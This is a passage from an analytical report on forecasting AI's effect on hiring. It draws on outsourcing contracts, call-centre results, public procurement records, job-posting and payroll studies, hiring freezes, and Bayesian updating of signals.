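Suppliers are increasingly accepting payment for results in place of hours worked. K Krithivasan, the chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), told Reuters that about 80% of contracts in its segment for finance, human resources and other business services now work this way. A person familiar with the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023. People who knew the terms also described two individual deals:

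- Cognizant and Daimler Truck agreed in February 2026 to split any cost savings from AI.
- HCLTech agreed in June 2025 to manage cloud systems for E.ON, a German utility, without payment for the first year. Later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results.

A supplier that bills by the hour loses revenue when it automates a task. One that charges for results has a much stronger reason to automate, because it keeps some or all of the money it saves on staff. The spread of results-based contracts is therefore a sign that suppliers will try to employ fewer people for each dollar of revenue. It also makes revenue a worse guide to their headcount.

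By August 2026, TCS was the only Indian IT company to have announced mass layoffs since the arrival of modern AI. It cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025. Others have warned that they may hire fewer graduates. This resembles what Raymond and Dillon found at GitHub's customers, where junior hiring fell without a measurable rise in departures. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, says the industry's traditional pyramid, with many junior engineers under a few senior ones, "is gone" because AI can do basic coding. That is his opinion, however, and TCS was also adding engineers who work in clients' offices to help them adopt AI.

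Work has also moved between suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 16% at Persistent Systems and by about a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, but by only 1% to 3% at the four largest Indian companies. Sandeep Kalra, who runs Persistent, said AI was helping it win larger deals, even though clients wanted the same work for 25% to 30% less. Some of the jobs that disappear at a large supplier may therefore reappear at a smaller one. Others may go to clients that use AI to bring work back in-house, where a few employees could replace a larger team of contractors. An analyst who follows only the biggest suppliers would overstate job losses when work moves to smaller suppliers, and could misjudge where the losses occur when clients bring work in-house.

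### Call centres: customer care grows while content moderation shrinks

Teleperformance, the French company now called TP, handles customer service for other businesses and moderates content for online platforms (a service it calls Trust & Safety). Its *2026 first half results* (2026) show that customer care, its largest line of business, grew by a low single-digit percentage in both of its main regions, while Trust & Safety shrank sharply. The company attributed the Trust & Safety decline in the Americas to faster automation and stronger competition.

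Group revenue fell by 1.7% after adjusting for currencies and acquisitions, but rose by 1.7% excluding Trust & Safety. If Trust & Safety provided about a tenth of revenue a year earlier, its revenue must have fallen by around 32%, or roughly €160 million in six months. It is unclear how much of that decline was due to automation, since competitors also took some of the work.

These results don't fit the expectation that AI will replace call-centre workers first. Clients such as banks and retailers could already buy AI agents for a dollar or two per query, yet they paid TP slightly more for customer care than before. AI may have answered simple questions while demand for help grew, or clients may have handed TP work that their own staff used to do. TP also reported strong growth in data services for AI, in which people prepare and check the data that developers use. This growth is an example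 of the reinstatement effect, though it doesn't show whether the content moderators got the new jobs.

Revenue is an imperfect proxy for employment in this industry because companies keep moving work to cheaper countries. If a client replaces an agent who costs it €3,000 a month with one who costs €1,000, TP's revenue from that job falls by two thirds without any automation. TP said this shift was accelerating. It also booked €109 million in restructuring costs in six months, for a programme that includes using AI in its own operations. Such costs usually include severance pay but can also include closing offices, so they cannot be converted directly into a number of jobs.

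The figures in TP's July 2026 release were a better guide to its later sales forecast than the optimistic description that came with them. TP's *2025 Annual Results* (2026) had reported 2.7% growth in its core services, and the July release confirmed a target of 0% to 2% growth for the whole group in 2026, with "commercial momentum building". But sales had fallen 1.7% in the first half, so reaching the target would have required growth of roughly 1.7% to 5.7% in the second. ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026) reported in November that the company now expected sales to fall.

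### Public contracts and business cases

Private companies rarely publish their contracts, so Reuters learned about the Daimler Truck and E.ON deals from unnamed sources. Governments disclose more. In the United States, USAspending.gov lists the supplier, value and dates of most federal contracts, including possible extensions, though usually not the text. In the United Kingdom, the Procurement Act 2023 generally requires public bodies to publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million, with sensitive parts removed. They must also set at least three performance measures for most such contracts and report each year how the supplier performed.

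These records can show when a service is due for renewal and whether its price has dropped. Planned staff savings are more likely to appear in the business case, which a public body writes to justify a project before spending money on it. UK Treasury guidance distinguishes benefits that release cash from those that do not, a distinction that matters for forecasting employment.

Suppose software saves 1,000 officials 30 minutes a day. At 7.5 hours a day, that equals the work of 67 full-time staff. If the department classes the saving as cash-releasing in its business case, it expects its wage bill to fall, perhaps by leaving 67 posts unfilled. It may not plan to cut any posts if it classes the saving as time that officials can spend on other work. A press release about "time worth 67 staff" could describe either plan. Officials write business cases to win approval, so a later budget that removes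 the posts is stronger evidence than the business case.

Public bodies may buy more outsourced labour even while AI improves. Teleperformance said new contracts, especially in public services and finance, helped its UK business grow strongly in the first half of 2026. A lost contract also does not prove that AI took over the work. Revenue in the company's specialised services fell by 3.9%, but would have fallen by only 1.7% without the loss of one large contract to manage visa applications. Another supplier may be doing that work now.

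### Clauses worth reading

A forecaster who can see a contract should look for terms that depend on how much work people will do. AI subscriptions have some of these terms, but outsourcing contracts tend to have more.

| Clause | What it may reveal | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volume guarantee | How much work the buyer expects the AI or supplier to handle | The minimum may be far below expected use |
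| Staffing baseline | How many people did the work before, and how many should do it later | The baseline may include vacant posts |
| Savings sharing | How far both sides expect costs to fall | Savings may come from cheaper locations |
| Payment by results | How confident the supplier is that it can deliver | The supplier may be underbidding to win the work |
| Licence conversion | Whether the buyer expects fewer users and more automated work | The buyer may never use the option |
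| Exit and renegotiation | How easily the buyer can cancel, or ask for a lower price | A short contract may only reflect uncertainty |

A small minimum purchase is very weak evidence of how much a buyer plans to automate. Fin sets a minimum of 50 resolutions a month for some customers, which would cost about $50 at its usual price. A commitment to pay for 50,000 a month would be much stronger evidence that the buyer plans to automate a large part of its support.

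The staffing baseline, which is the number of workers a contract assumes, is probably the most useful clause for forecasting employment. If a call-centre contract assumes 200 agents in the first year and 150 in the second for the same number of calls, both sides have agreed on a forecast and attached money to it. If the number of calls is not held constant, a separate forecast of call volume would show whether the reduction comes from automation or from an expected fall in calls.

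Savings-sharing clauses need a baseline too, and suppliers have a reason to inflate it. If a service used to cost $10 million a year and now costs $8 million, an equal split of the saving gives the supplier $1 million. If the supplier persuades the client that the old cost was $11 million, its share rises to $1.5 million, and AI appears to have saved 50% more than it did.

Exit terms affect which workers lose their jobs when a contract ends. In the United Kingdom, TUPE employment rules often transfer staff to the new supplier when a service contract changes hands, and bidders normally receive information about those staff. The old supplier's headcount may therefore fall by hundreds while few people lose their jobs. If the new supplier bids on the basis of fewer staff than it would inherit, that is a better sign of substitution than the fall in headcount.

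### Unused licences, abandoned pilots and rehiring

Some purchases have no effect on work. Software buyers call a licence that nobody uses "shelfware", and Sierra says payment by results avoids this waste. Salesforce does not carry unused credits over to the next subscription term, so a customer that buys $50,000 of credits and uses only a fifth of them has effectively paid $0.50 per action instead of $0.10. A payment record would show $50,000 however many credits the customer used.

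Pilots are even weaker evidence, because they can cost the buyer nothing. Fin offers a 14-day free trial, and E.ON's first year with HCLTech was free. Teleperformance counted more than 1,100 AI projects in progress at the end of June 2026, 2.3 times as many as a year earlier, but the count does not show how many will continue or affect staffing. A company that cancels a pilot has little reason to announce the cancellation, so public reports of pilots probably make adoption look more successful than it is.

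A renewal is more informative than a first purchase, especially if the company paid full price and buys more the second time. To tell whether AI is replacing staff or handling extra work, a forecaster could compare the renewal with the company's outsourcing contract. If the company pays for more AI resolutions and fewer outsourced agents while its customer base is steady, AI is probably replacing agents. If it buys more of both, demand is growing fast enough to need both.

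Companies can also reverse course after cutting too many jobs. If they then use on-demand workers, as Klarna did for customer support, their payments to contractors or outsourcing firms may rise while their own headcount stays the same. The reversal could therefore appear in those payments before it appears in job advertisements.

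## Job postings and hiring freezes

The staffing terms in a contract are usually private, but job postings are public, and a company that plans to hire fewer people will normally advertise fewer jobs. In 2026, economists at three parts of the US Federal Reserve used counts of postings to look for an effect of AI. The Dallas team found that AI was already reducing postings. The New York team saw little sign of a distinct AI effect, and the team at the Board in Washington found no fall in postings at the firms and industries that used AI most. All three teams used data from Lightcast, which collects online postings, so their findings differ mainly because they linked postings to AI in different ways.

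### What a posting measures

A job posting is evidence that an employer wants to hire, but not that anyone was hired, so Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, treats postings as a proxy for hiring demand. Some advertised jobs stay unfilled, and one posting can lead to several hires. Other jobs never appear online because the employer promotes somebody, asks staff for recommendations or uses a recruiter. Dodini and Smith report in the Dallas study, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, that Lightcast's data underrepresent openings in farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. This matters less for office work, which includes most of the jobs exposed to AI.

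Employers also advertise the same job in several places. Lightcast searches more than 220,000 online sources a day and removes duplicates, according to *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026). Duplicates it misses would distort a trend only if employers changed how many job boards they use.

It also matters whether an analyst counts new postings or open ones. An employer that posts ten jobs a month and takes a month to fill each has ten open at any time. If each job starts to take two months to fill, the employer will have 20 open, although it is hiring no more people than before.

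AI may be making postings a less reliable measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to create more postings, with less intention of filling them. Suppose a firm publishes ten postings a month and hires eight people. After its managers start writing postings with AI, it publishes 12 and hires six. Postings have risen by 20% while hiring has fallen by 25%.

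Postings can also fall when an employer isn't trying to shrink. A firm that loses 20 people a month and replaces them all needs to advertise about 20 jobs. If only 15 people leave, it can advertise 25% fewer jobs and keep the same headcount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separation rates had both fallen since 2022 across age groups, so some of the drop in postings is probably due to fewer people leaving.

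### Comparing occupations and comparing firms

Researchers can link postings to AI by occupation, using an exposure score, or by firm, using a test for adoption. An exposure score covers every employer, but it treats two programming jobs alike even if only one of the employers uses AI. To identify adopters, studies usually look for firms whose postings ask for AI skills. Indeed Hiring Lab found that about 2% of firms had at least one posting mentioning AI in 2018 and almost 6% did by the end of 2025. Half of the 1% of firms with the most postings had at least one that mentioned AI, but few smaller firms did. A company that buys an AI assistant for its existing clerks may never mention AI in a posting, so the test misses many adopters.

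Firms that mention AI in their job postings differ from other firms in ways that could affect hiring. Schubert estimates that a ten-percentage-point higher share of postings offering remote work in 2021–22 raised the share of a firm's postings mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. Remote work can slow learning on the job and so make young recruits less valuable, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research brief from Stanford's SIEPR. Researchers who compare firms could therefore attribute a fall in junior hiring to AI when remote work caused it.

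Another weakness of exposure scores is that they usually stay fixed while employers rewrite jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which ones AI could speed up. The average exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

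By one estimate, 52% of the decline in job postings' exposure to AI since late 2023 came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39% came from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. The rest came from the two happening together. Counting postings by occupation would miss the changes in tasks. But exposure had started to fall before ChatGPT was released, so AI may not have caused all of these changes.

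### The three Federal Reserve studies

In their Dallas study, Dodini and Smith scored occupations using estimates from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, of the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can automate, or its "exposure". The estimates are based partly on how people use Claude. Exposure is nearly 5% for medical records technicians. Dodini and Smith compared Texas job postings for more and less exposed occupations within the same industry. For each ten percentage points of extra exposure, postings had fallen by 5% by the end of 2023 and by about 8% by early 2025, relative to the period before ChatGPT. Results for the whole country were similar.

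Dodini and Smith also followed firms that advertised jobs throughout the period. The more exposed of these firms had cut their total postings by 8% to 9% by early 2026, so the decline did not come mainly from new companies that needed fewer people. For Texas as a whole, they estimate that AI reduced postings by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

The New York study, Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), also used Anthropic's measure. It compared US occupations that scored at least 0.2 out of 1 with all others, each quarter from 2018. Postings for the exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, but the fall began before 2022, did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023. Within exposed occupations, junior and senior postings moved roughly in parallel. The three economists conclude that AI may be contributing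 to the slowdown in hiring but is not its main cause.

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board measured AI adoption instead of exposure. They first used a Census Bureau survey to test whether greater AI use in an industry led to fewer postings up to a year later. Seven of their eight estimates linked greater AI use to more postings, though only one was statistically significant. They then studied more than a million firms, measuring adoption by the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. Taken at face value, the results imply that AI raised postings by 0.04% to 0.13% in 2025. Liu and Webber regard this as effectively zero and doubt that AI caused even that much.

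| | Dallas Fed | New York Fed | Federal Reserve Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | May 2026 | March 2026 |
| Link to AI | Exposure of occupations and of firms' earlier postings | Exposure of occupations | Adoption by industries and firms |
| Comparison | Occupations in the same industry | Occupations across the economy | The same industry or firm at different levels of adoption |
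| Start of analysis | Before ChatGPT | 2018 | September 2023 |
| Main result | About 8% fewer postings per ten points of exposure | A relative fall that began before ChatGPT | No fall |

### Why the three studies disagree

The Dallas and New York studies both found that occupations exposed to AI lost postings relative to others, so their findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. How to interpret that decline depends mainly on the trend before ChatGPT, which Dodini and Smith do not discuss in their article. If postings for exposed occupations had already been falling by 0.8% a quarter relative to the rest, they would have dropped by nearly 8% after ten quarters even if AI had no effect.

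A general slump in technology or finance does not distort the Dallas comparison, however, because it compares jobs within an industry. The New York study adjusts for lasting differences between occupations and for economy-wide changes, but industry slumps could still account for some of the decline it found.

The Board's result could also be consistent with the one from Dallas. Suppose employers used to post 100 jobs exposed to AI and 100 others, and now post 96 and 104. Exposed postings have fallen by almost 8% relative to the rest, yet the total is still 200. Liu and Webber suggest that firms may have offset losses in some occupations in this way. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dodini and Smith found that exposed firms cut their total postings too. But their estimate of a 2.6% fall across Texas is less secure than their comparison of occupations, because the true fall in the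 total was smaller if AI led employers to advertise more of the less exposed jobs.

Liu and Webber's data also start late. In the Dallas study, more than half of the 8% fall had happened by the end of 2023, only a few months after the Board's data begin. And because a firm has to be hiring to advertise for AI skills, their test for adoption tends to pick out firms that are already expanding. When a firm posted more AI jobs, it also had more postings overall a month later, but the link was gone after a year, as would happen if the firm had just had a burst of hiring.

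The Board's industry estimates are also fairly imprecise. About 10% of businesses in the Census survey used AI and 14% planned to. At those rates, four of the eight estimates are compatible with a 2.6% fall in postings. The evidence that employers now advertise relatively fewer jobs in exposed occupations is therefore stronger than the evidence about total postings, and even the Dallas estimate of the total effect is small.

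### Firms that recruit people to install AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger used a stricter test for adoption. They searched 198.8 million US postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and found 603,152 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 postings for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to introduce or run generative AI in a company's work. The 10,433 firms that had published such a posting counted as adopters. They made up 3.7% of firms in the sample but 16% of employment.

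The test seems to identify firms where people use AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of job descriptions on employees' online profiles that mentioned generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

A firm's first integrator posting also gives an approximate date for its adoption. Junior employment at adopters moved in line with that at other firms for two years before this date. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after two years. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9% fall when they measured every adopter from early 2023. A single shock to the whole economy is less likely to explain the 8% fall than the 9% fall, because the 8% figure is measured from dates that differ between firms.

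They report that adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers a quarter, "about an 80 percent reduction", but that percentage seems too high. They divide the fall by 5.1, which appears to be the average for all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as the others. An average adopter hired 29.9 people a quarter, of whom roughly half, or 15, were junior, so its junior hiring fell by about 25 percent.

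The smaller figure also fits the change in headcount. Junior departures fell by 1.1 a quarter, which leaves a net loss of 2.9 people a quarter. Over six quarters that is about 17 people, or 8% of the roughly 226 junior staff at an average adopter. If junior hiring had dropped by 80%, the loss would have been several times larger.

Adopters' total postings also fell relative to other firms' from early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger take this as a sign that adopters wanted fewer people, rather than just struggling to find them. Their posting data begin only in late 2021, near the peak of a hiring boom, and do not separate junior from senior jobs. Adopters had expanded their senior staff unusually fast in 2021, so part of the fall may reflect the end of that boom. Much of the fall also happened before the Board's analysis starts, which may help explain why Liu and Webber found no decline at firms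 that asked for AI skills.

### Young workers on company payrolls

Payroll data avoid the question of whether an employer meant to fill a posting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 million and 5 million workers at firms that were in the data throughout. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This is the study's 19% gap between the two groups (1 − 0.89/1.10), up from 15% in July 2025.

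This gap arose because employers hired fewer people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The best evidence that AI played a part is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but did not fall in the same way where they use it for help with their own work. One standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10% lower employment for the youngest group, and the association weakened with age. A general slump would not obviously produce this pattern.

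The size of the effect is much less certain. In a longer-running sample of firms, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the drop to 9 points. If AI affects these jobs because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

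National data also show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The survey figure was not statistically different from zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and attribute part of it to the Bureau's recent changes to how it weights the survey.

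### The interest-rate objection

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that higher interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and months before ChatGPT came out in November. Almost half of the job losses that the payroll study had recorded for young software engineers and customer-service workers when they wrote had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies. Google sells AI and may not want it blamed for unemployment, but anyone with the Lightcast data can check when postings peaked.

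They also show how a general hiring freeze could appear to single out the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 loses its 25-year-olds and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by 25%. Each older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it as others age out. The youngest group would therefore shrink relative to the others even if employers cut junior and senior hiring equally. This is consistent with the parallel fall in junior and senior postings.

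Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction jobs are very sensitive to rates and AI can do little of the work. In their later payroll estimates, adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the fall for young workers, from 17.9% to 17.8%. But the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, so they may not show how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap also remained when the researchers left out technology firms, which is more reassuring than the interest-rate adjustment.

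They also respond to the ageing argument by pointing to a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs depend on new recruits to a more similar extent, so a general hiring freeze should not produce a large gap between them.

The pandemic explains part of the decline. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and has fallen by about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that fall, which were over by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 need a different explanation.

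Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that AI was probably not the only cause of the early decline. When they allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, the gap became noticeable only in 2024. It has kept widening since, while interest rates stabilised and then fell, so rates alone can't easily explain it. The researchers reported in August 2026 that these firm-adjusted estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of method, so the evidence on timing is only suggestive. AI is a plausible cause of some of the decline since 2024, but a poor explanation for the decline in 2022, when postings were already falling before ChatGPT's release. It could explain much of the drop in early 2023 only if employers stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

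### Rules that make managers consider AI before hiring

Some companies have put that expectation into their hiring rules. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, told staff that teams must show why AI could not do the work before asking for more people. Later that month Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, said teams would get new posts only if they could not automate more of their work. After public criticism, he said the company was hiring at the same pace as before.

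Such a rule is easy to announce, but it may have little effect if managers can satisfy it with a paragraph of explanation. Its effect is also hard to measure from inside the company. Suppose managers used to request 100 positions a year and get 80. Under the new rule, they request only 60 because they expect refusals, and they get 54. The approval rate rises from 80% to 90%, while hiring falls by about a third. An outsider could see any fall in Shopify's or Duolingo's job postings, but not which positions managers had decided not to request.

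Human resources executives say that AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and "hiring avoidance" than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. A freeze in one function is more useful to a forecaster than a company-wide rule because it identifies the work that managers expect AI to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. The plan covered five years and about 26,000 back-office jobs in departments such as human resources. IBM could have reached its target without dismissing anybody if 6% of the original 26,000 workers left each year and it hired nobody in their place.

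In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. It had rewritten some junior jobs so that, for example, new programmers would do less routine coding and spend more time with customers. This may not be a reversal, because IBM could hire more junior programmers and still employ fewer people in its back office. IBM also did not say how many entry-level staff it had been hiring, and tripling a very low number might not restore the earlier level. Its changes to junior jobs resemble those that Wang and colleagues found in postings, which suggests that employers may resume junior hiring without bringing back the old junior tasks.

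### Telling an AI freeze from weak demand

Weak demand reduces the total work a firm has to do (T in the labour identity), whereas AI raises output per worker (a) or reduces the share of the work that people do (m). To tell the two apart, a forecaster can look at which jobs the firm stops advertising, when it stops and what happens to its output.

| Reason for the freeze | Jobs affected | Likely timing | Output |
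|---|---|---|---|
| AI is doing the work | Those whose tasks the product can do | Some months after the firm starts using it | Steady or rising |
| Managers expect AI to do the work | Those they think AI will take over | Before the product is in use, or soon after | May fall behind if the product disappoints |
| The firm needs money for AI | Many kinds, including jobs AI cannot do | Around a large spending commitment | May fall, unless staff work harder |
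| Demand is weak | Most kinds, often junior jobs first | After orders or sales drop | Falling |

A fall in junior hiring alone is weak evidence of AI automation, because young workers tend to suffer most in any downturn. It is better to compare junior jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do. Raymond and Dillon did this by comparing code-heavy junior roles with other junior technical roles.

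The date of a purchase helps separate real savings from expected ones. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment started to fall about six months after a firm first advertised for an AI integrator. A company that freezes hiring in the same week it signs a contract cannot yet have measured any savings from the product. It may be acting on the vendor's promises or cutting costs to pay for the product.

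Output is the most direct test of weak demand, but few outsiders have data on it. Suppose two companies each have 200 support agents who resolve 160,000 customer queries a month. Both freeze hiring, and after a year each has 180 agents. The first still resolves 160,000 queries, so output per agent has risen by 11%. The second receives and resolves only 144,000, so output per agent has not changed. Their job postings and headcounts would look the same. Even the first company might not be benefiting from AI, since its staff could be working longer hours or it could be paying an outsourcing firm to answer some queries.

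A forecaster without such data can wait for sales to recover. A company that stopped hiring because of weak demand should then start advertising the same jobs again, while one that has automated the work has less reason to. SIEPR reports that postings for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year, so part of the earlier slump was probably temporary. AI could also be helping to create some of the new openings, since cheaper programming may have led companies to want more software.

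## Combining the signals into a forecast

In the same month, a company may spend more on AI, advertise fewer clerical jobs and tell its staff that AI will replace nobody. How much weight a forecaster should give each signal depends on how often it has misled people before and on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

### Choosing a target

The number of jobs a company will lose to AI is a poor forecasting target because nobody can observe how many people the company would have employed without AI. For example, large firms told the Atlanta Fed that they expected AI to cut their employment by 0.8% in 2026, but nobody could confirm that from year-end payrolls.

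A better target is the number of people a company hires into a specific function over the next 12 months. The forecast "Company X will hire no more than 160 customer-support agents in 2027, by Revelio Labs' estimate" specifies the firm, the function, the period and the source used to resolve it. The forecaster should also list the job titles that count, since a company may rename its support agents, and state whether contractors count.

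The threshold has to be far enough from normal hiring that chance alone rarely crosses it. If hires are independent of one another, a team that normally hires 200 people a year will hire 160 or fewer in only about one year in 500, but a team that normally hires 20 will hire 16 or fewer in more than one year in five. Companies often recruit in batches, which makes both drops more likely. Forecasters should therefore pool small teams across similar firms.

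Hiring can also fall as forecast for reasons other than AI, such as weak sales, so an accurate forecast does not prove that AI caused the fall.

### Judging each signal

Lead time is how far ahead of a change in hiring the signal appears. The error rate consists of two numbers: the share of firms cutting hiring that don't show the signal, and the share of other firms that do. How hard the signal is to fake depends on what a company would have to spend or risk to send it when it is untrue. Coverage and public access determine which firms a forecaster can study.

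In the table, (M) marks what studies, records or laws establish, and (J) marks a judgement.

| Signal | Lead time | Errors | Cost of faking | Coverage | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Unknown; about 95% of AI productivity remarks on earnings calls concern the future (M) | High; more talk did not lead to more AI staff (M) | Very low (J) | Mostly large and listed firms (J) | Open (M) |
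| Specific filing language | Unknown for hiring | Probably lower than for general talk (J) | Moderate, since false filings risk penalties (J) | Listed firms (M) | Open (M) |
| Vendor payments | Months (J) | Good on timing, poor on direction (J) | At least the price of the software (J) | 21,559 US firms in the main study, probably skewed towards technology (M) | Private; researchers publish averages (M) |
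| Contract reviews | About five months (M) | Only about one in five firms had the tool because of the review (M) | High, since firms set most dates before the product existed (J) | 5,414 large firms in one study (M) | Private, apart from some public contracts (M) |
| Contract terms | Perhaps a year or more (J) | Unknown; probably low for staffing baselines (J) | High, since money depends on them (J) | Mostly outsourced work (J) | Private, apart from large public contracts (M) |
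| Contractor spending | Unknown; plausibly earlier than employee hiring (J) | High as a guide to employees (J) | Moderate, since firms can switch to direct contracts (J) | Firms that use freelancers (M) | Private (M) |
| Job postings | Weeks to months (J) | Moderate; some advertised jobs stay unfilled (J) | Low (J) | Most office work; thin for farming and construction (M) | Open (M) |
| Layoff notices | None for hiring; typically 60 days before a layoff (M) | Few false alarms, but they miss hiring cuts (J) | High, since the law requires them (J) | Larger US employers (M) | Open (M) |

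The errors column is the weakest. No one appears to have published both error rates for any of the eight signals in predicting later hiring in a named function, so any ranking of the signals is partly a judgement.

For a group of large companies, contract reviews currently look like the best signal, because researchers have measured their lead time and the method removes much of the selection bias. For a single company, the staffing baseline in an outsourcing contract would probably be better, but few outsiders can see one. Most outsiders would do better to track job postings in the relevant function and compare them with the company's other postings and with those of similar companies. Layoff notices are reliable but come too late to be useful for forecasting.

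An experiment supports ranking stated plans low. In the survey described in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave some German employers information about automation. Those employers became 9.4 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt AI, but their job advertisements did not detectably change over the next four months. Four months may have been too short, since technical hiring in the Copilot study took about five months to respond even after a contract review.

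### Studies that compare several signals

No study appears to have compared how well statements, payments, contracts and postings predict later hiring. The closest is *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), which compared five measures of firms' exposure to AI as predictors of job postings at listed US companies.

The researchers' main measure comes from share prices. They used records of AI agent use from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. Agents can carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. The researchers checked whether each company's shares tended to rise in weeks when agent use grew quickly, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Companies whose shares did so had high "agentic" exposure. A second measure used the same method for AI use in general. The other three were occupational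 exposure scores, averaged over the jobs each company advertised.

The researchers then looked at the six months after September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent. Postings grew 4.7% less at companies with one standard deviation more agentic exposure. The difference was mainly in non-senior jobs. General AI exposure had no significant link with postings once the researchers included agentic exposure. None of the three occupational scores significantly predicted postings at the 5% level after adjustments for industry and company characteristics.

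Agentic exposure would still help little in forecasting a single company's posting growth. By itself it explained about 1% of the variation between companies over those six months. Adding industry, size, past sales growth and other characteristics raised this to about 4%. Share prices may also reflect investors' guesses about restructuring that would have happened without AI. The study predicts postings, so it cannot show how well postings predict hires.

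Two other studies compared how well signals predicted outcomes other than employment. Li found that a company's share of AI staff predicted its later AI patents, while its talk about AI did not. *Do AI Adoption Signals Predict Company Performance?* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the source of Larridin's finding on specific disclosures, tested several signals against revenue growth at roughly 500 large companies. Only the specificity of AI disclosures in annual reports remained significant after adjustments for sector, size and earlier growth. Revenue grew eight percentage points faster at companies with the most specific disclosures than at those with the least specific.

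That team also tried to measure what share of each company's hiring was for people to build AI. Companies' rankings in June and July 2026 correlated at only 0.54, so a forecaster who relied on one month of AI job postings would often mistake noise for a difference between companies.

### Updating a forecast with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a new signal should change a forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 comparable firms will let AI take over enough customer-support work to hire noticeably fewer agents next year. Before seeing any signal, a forecaster should give each firm a 20% chance, called the prior. For a real forecast, the prior would have to come from past outcomes. S&P Global found that 24% of enterprises made headcount reduction a priority for their AI projects, but that figure can't be used as the prior because it doesn't show how many of them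 reduced headcount.

A signal then appears at 60% of the substituting firms and at 20% of the others. That makes 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, or 28 firms in all. Since 12 of these 28 will substitute, the chance for a firm with the signal is 43%. As a formula:

P = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here P is the updated chance, p is the prior, h is the share of substituting firms that show the signal, and f is the share of other firms that show it. The table compares this signal with a public statement that AI is "transforming" customer service, made by 50% of substituting firms and 45% of others.

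| | Stronger signal | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting firms with it (of 20) | 12 | 10 |
| Other firms with it (of 80) | 16 | 36 |
| Chance of substitution if present | 43% | 22% |
| Chance of substitution if absent | 11% | 19% |

Half of the firms that replace workers make the statement about AI, but it barely changes the forecast because nearly half of the other firms make it too. Any analyst who looked only at companies that had replaced workers would overrate the statement, because they wouldn't see how often other companies made it.

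### Why signals do not simply add up

A forecaster can apply the formula again for each additional signal only if the signals are independent within each group. Among substituting firms, for example, those with the first signal must be no more likely than the rest to have the second. If the signals are independent in this way, a second signal of the same strength raises the probability from 43% to 69%, and a third raises it to 87%.

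If the second signal is a press release that always accompanies the first, the chance stays at 43%. Most cases fall in between. Suppose that among firms with the first signal, the second appears at 80% of those that will substitute and 60% of those that won't. The chance then rises from 43% to only 50%.

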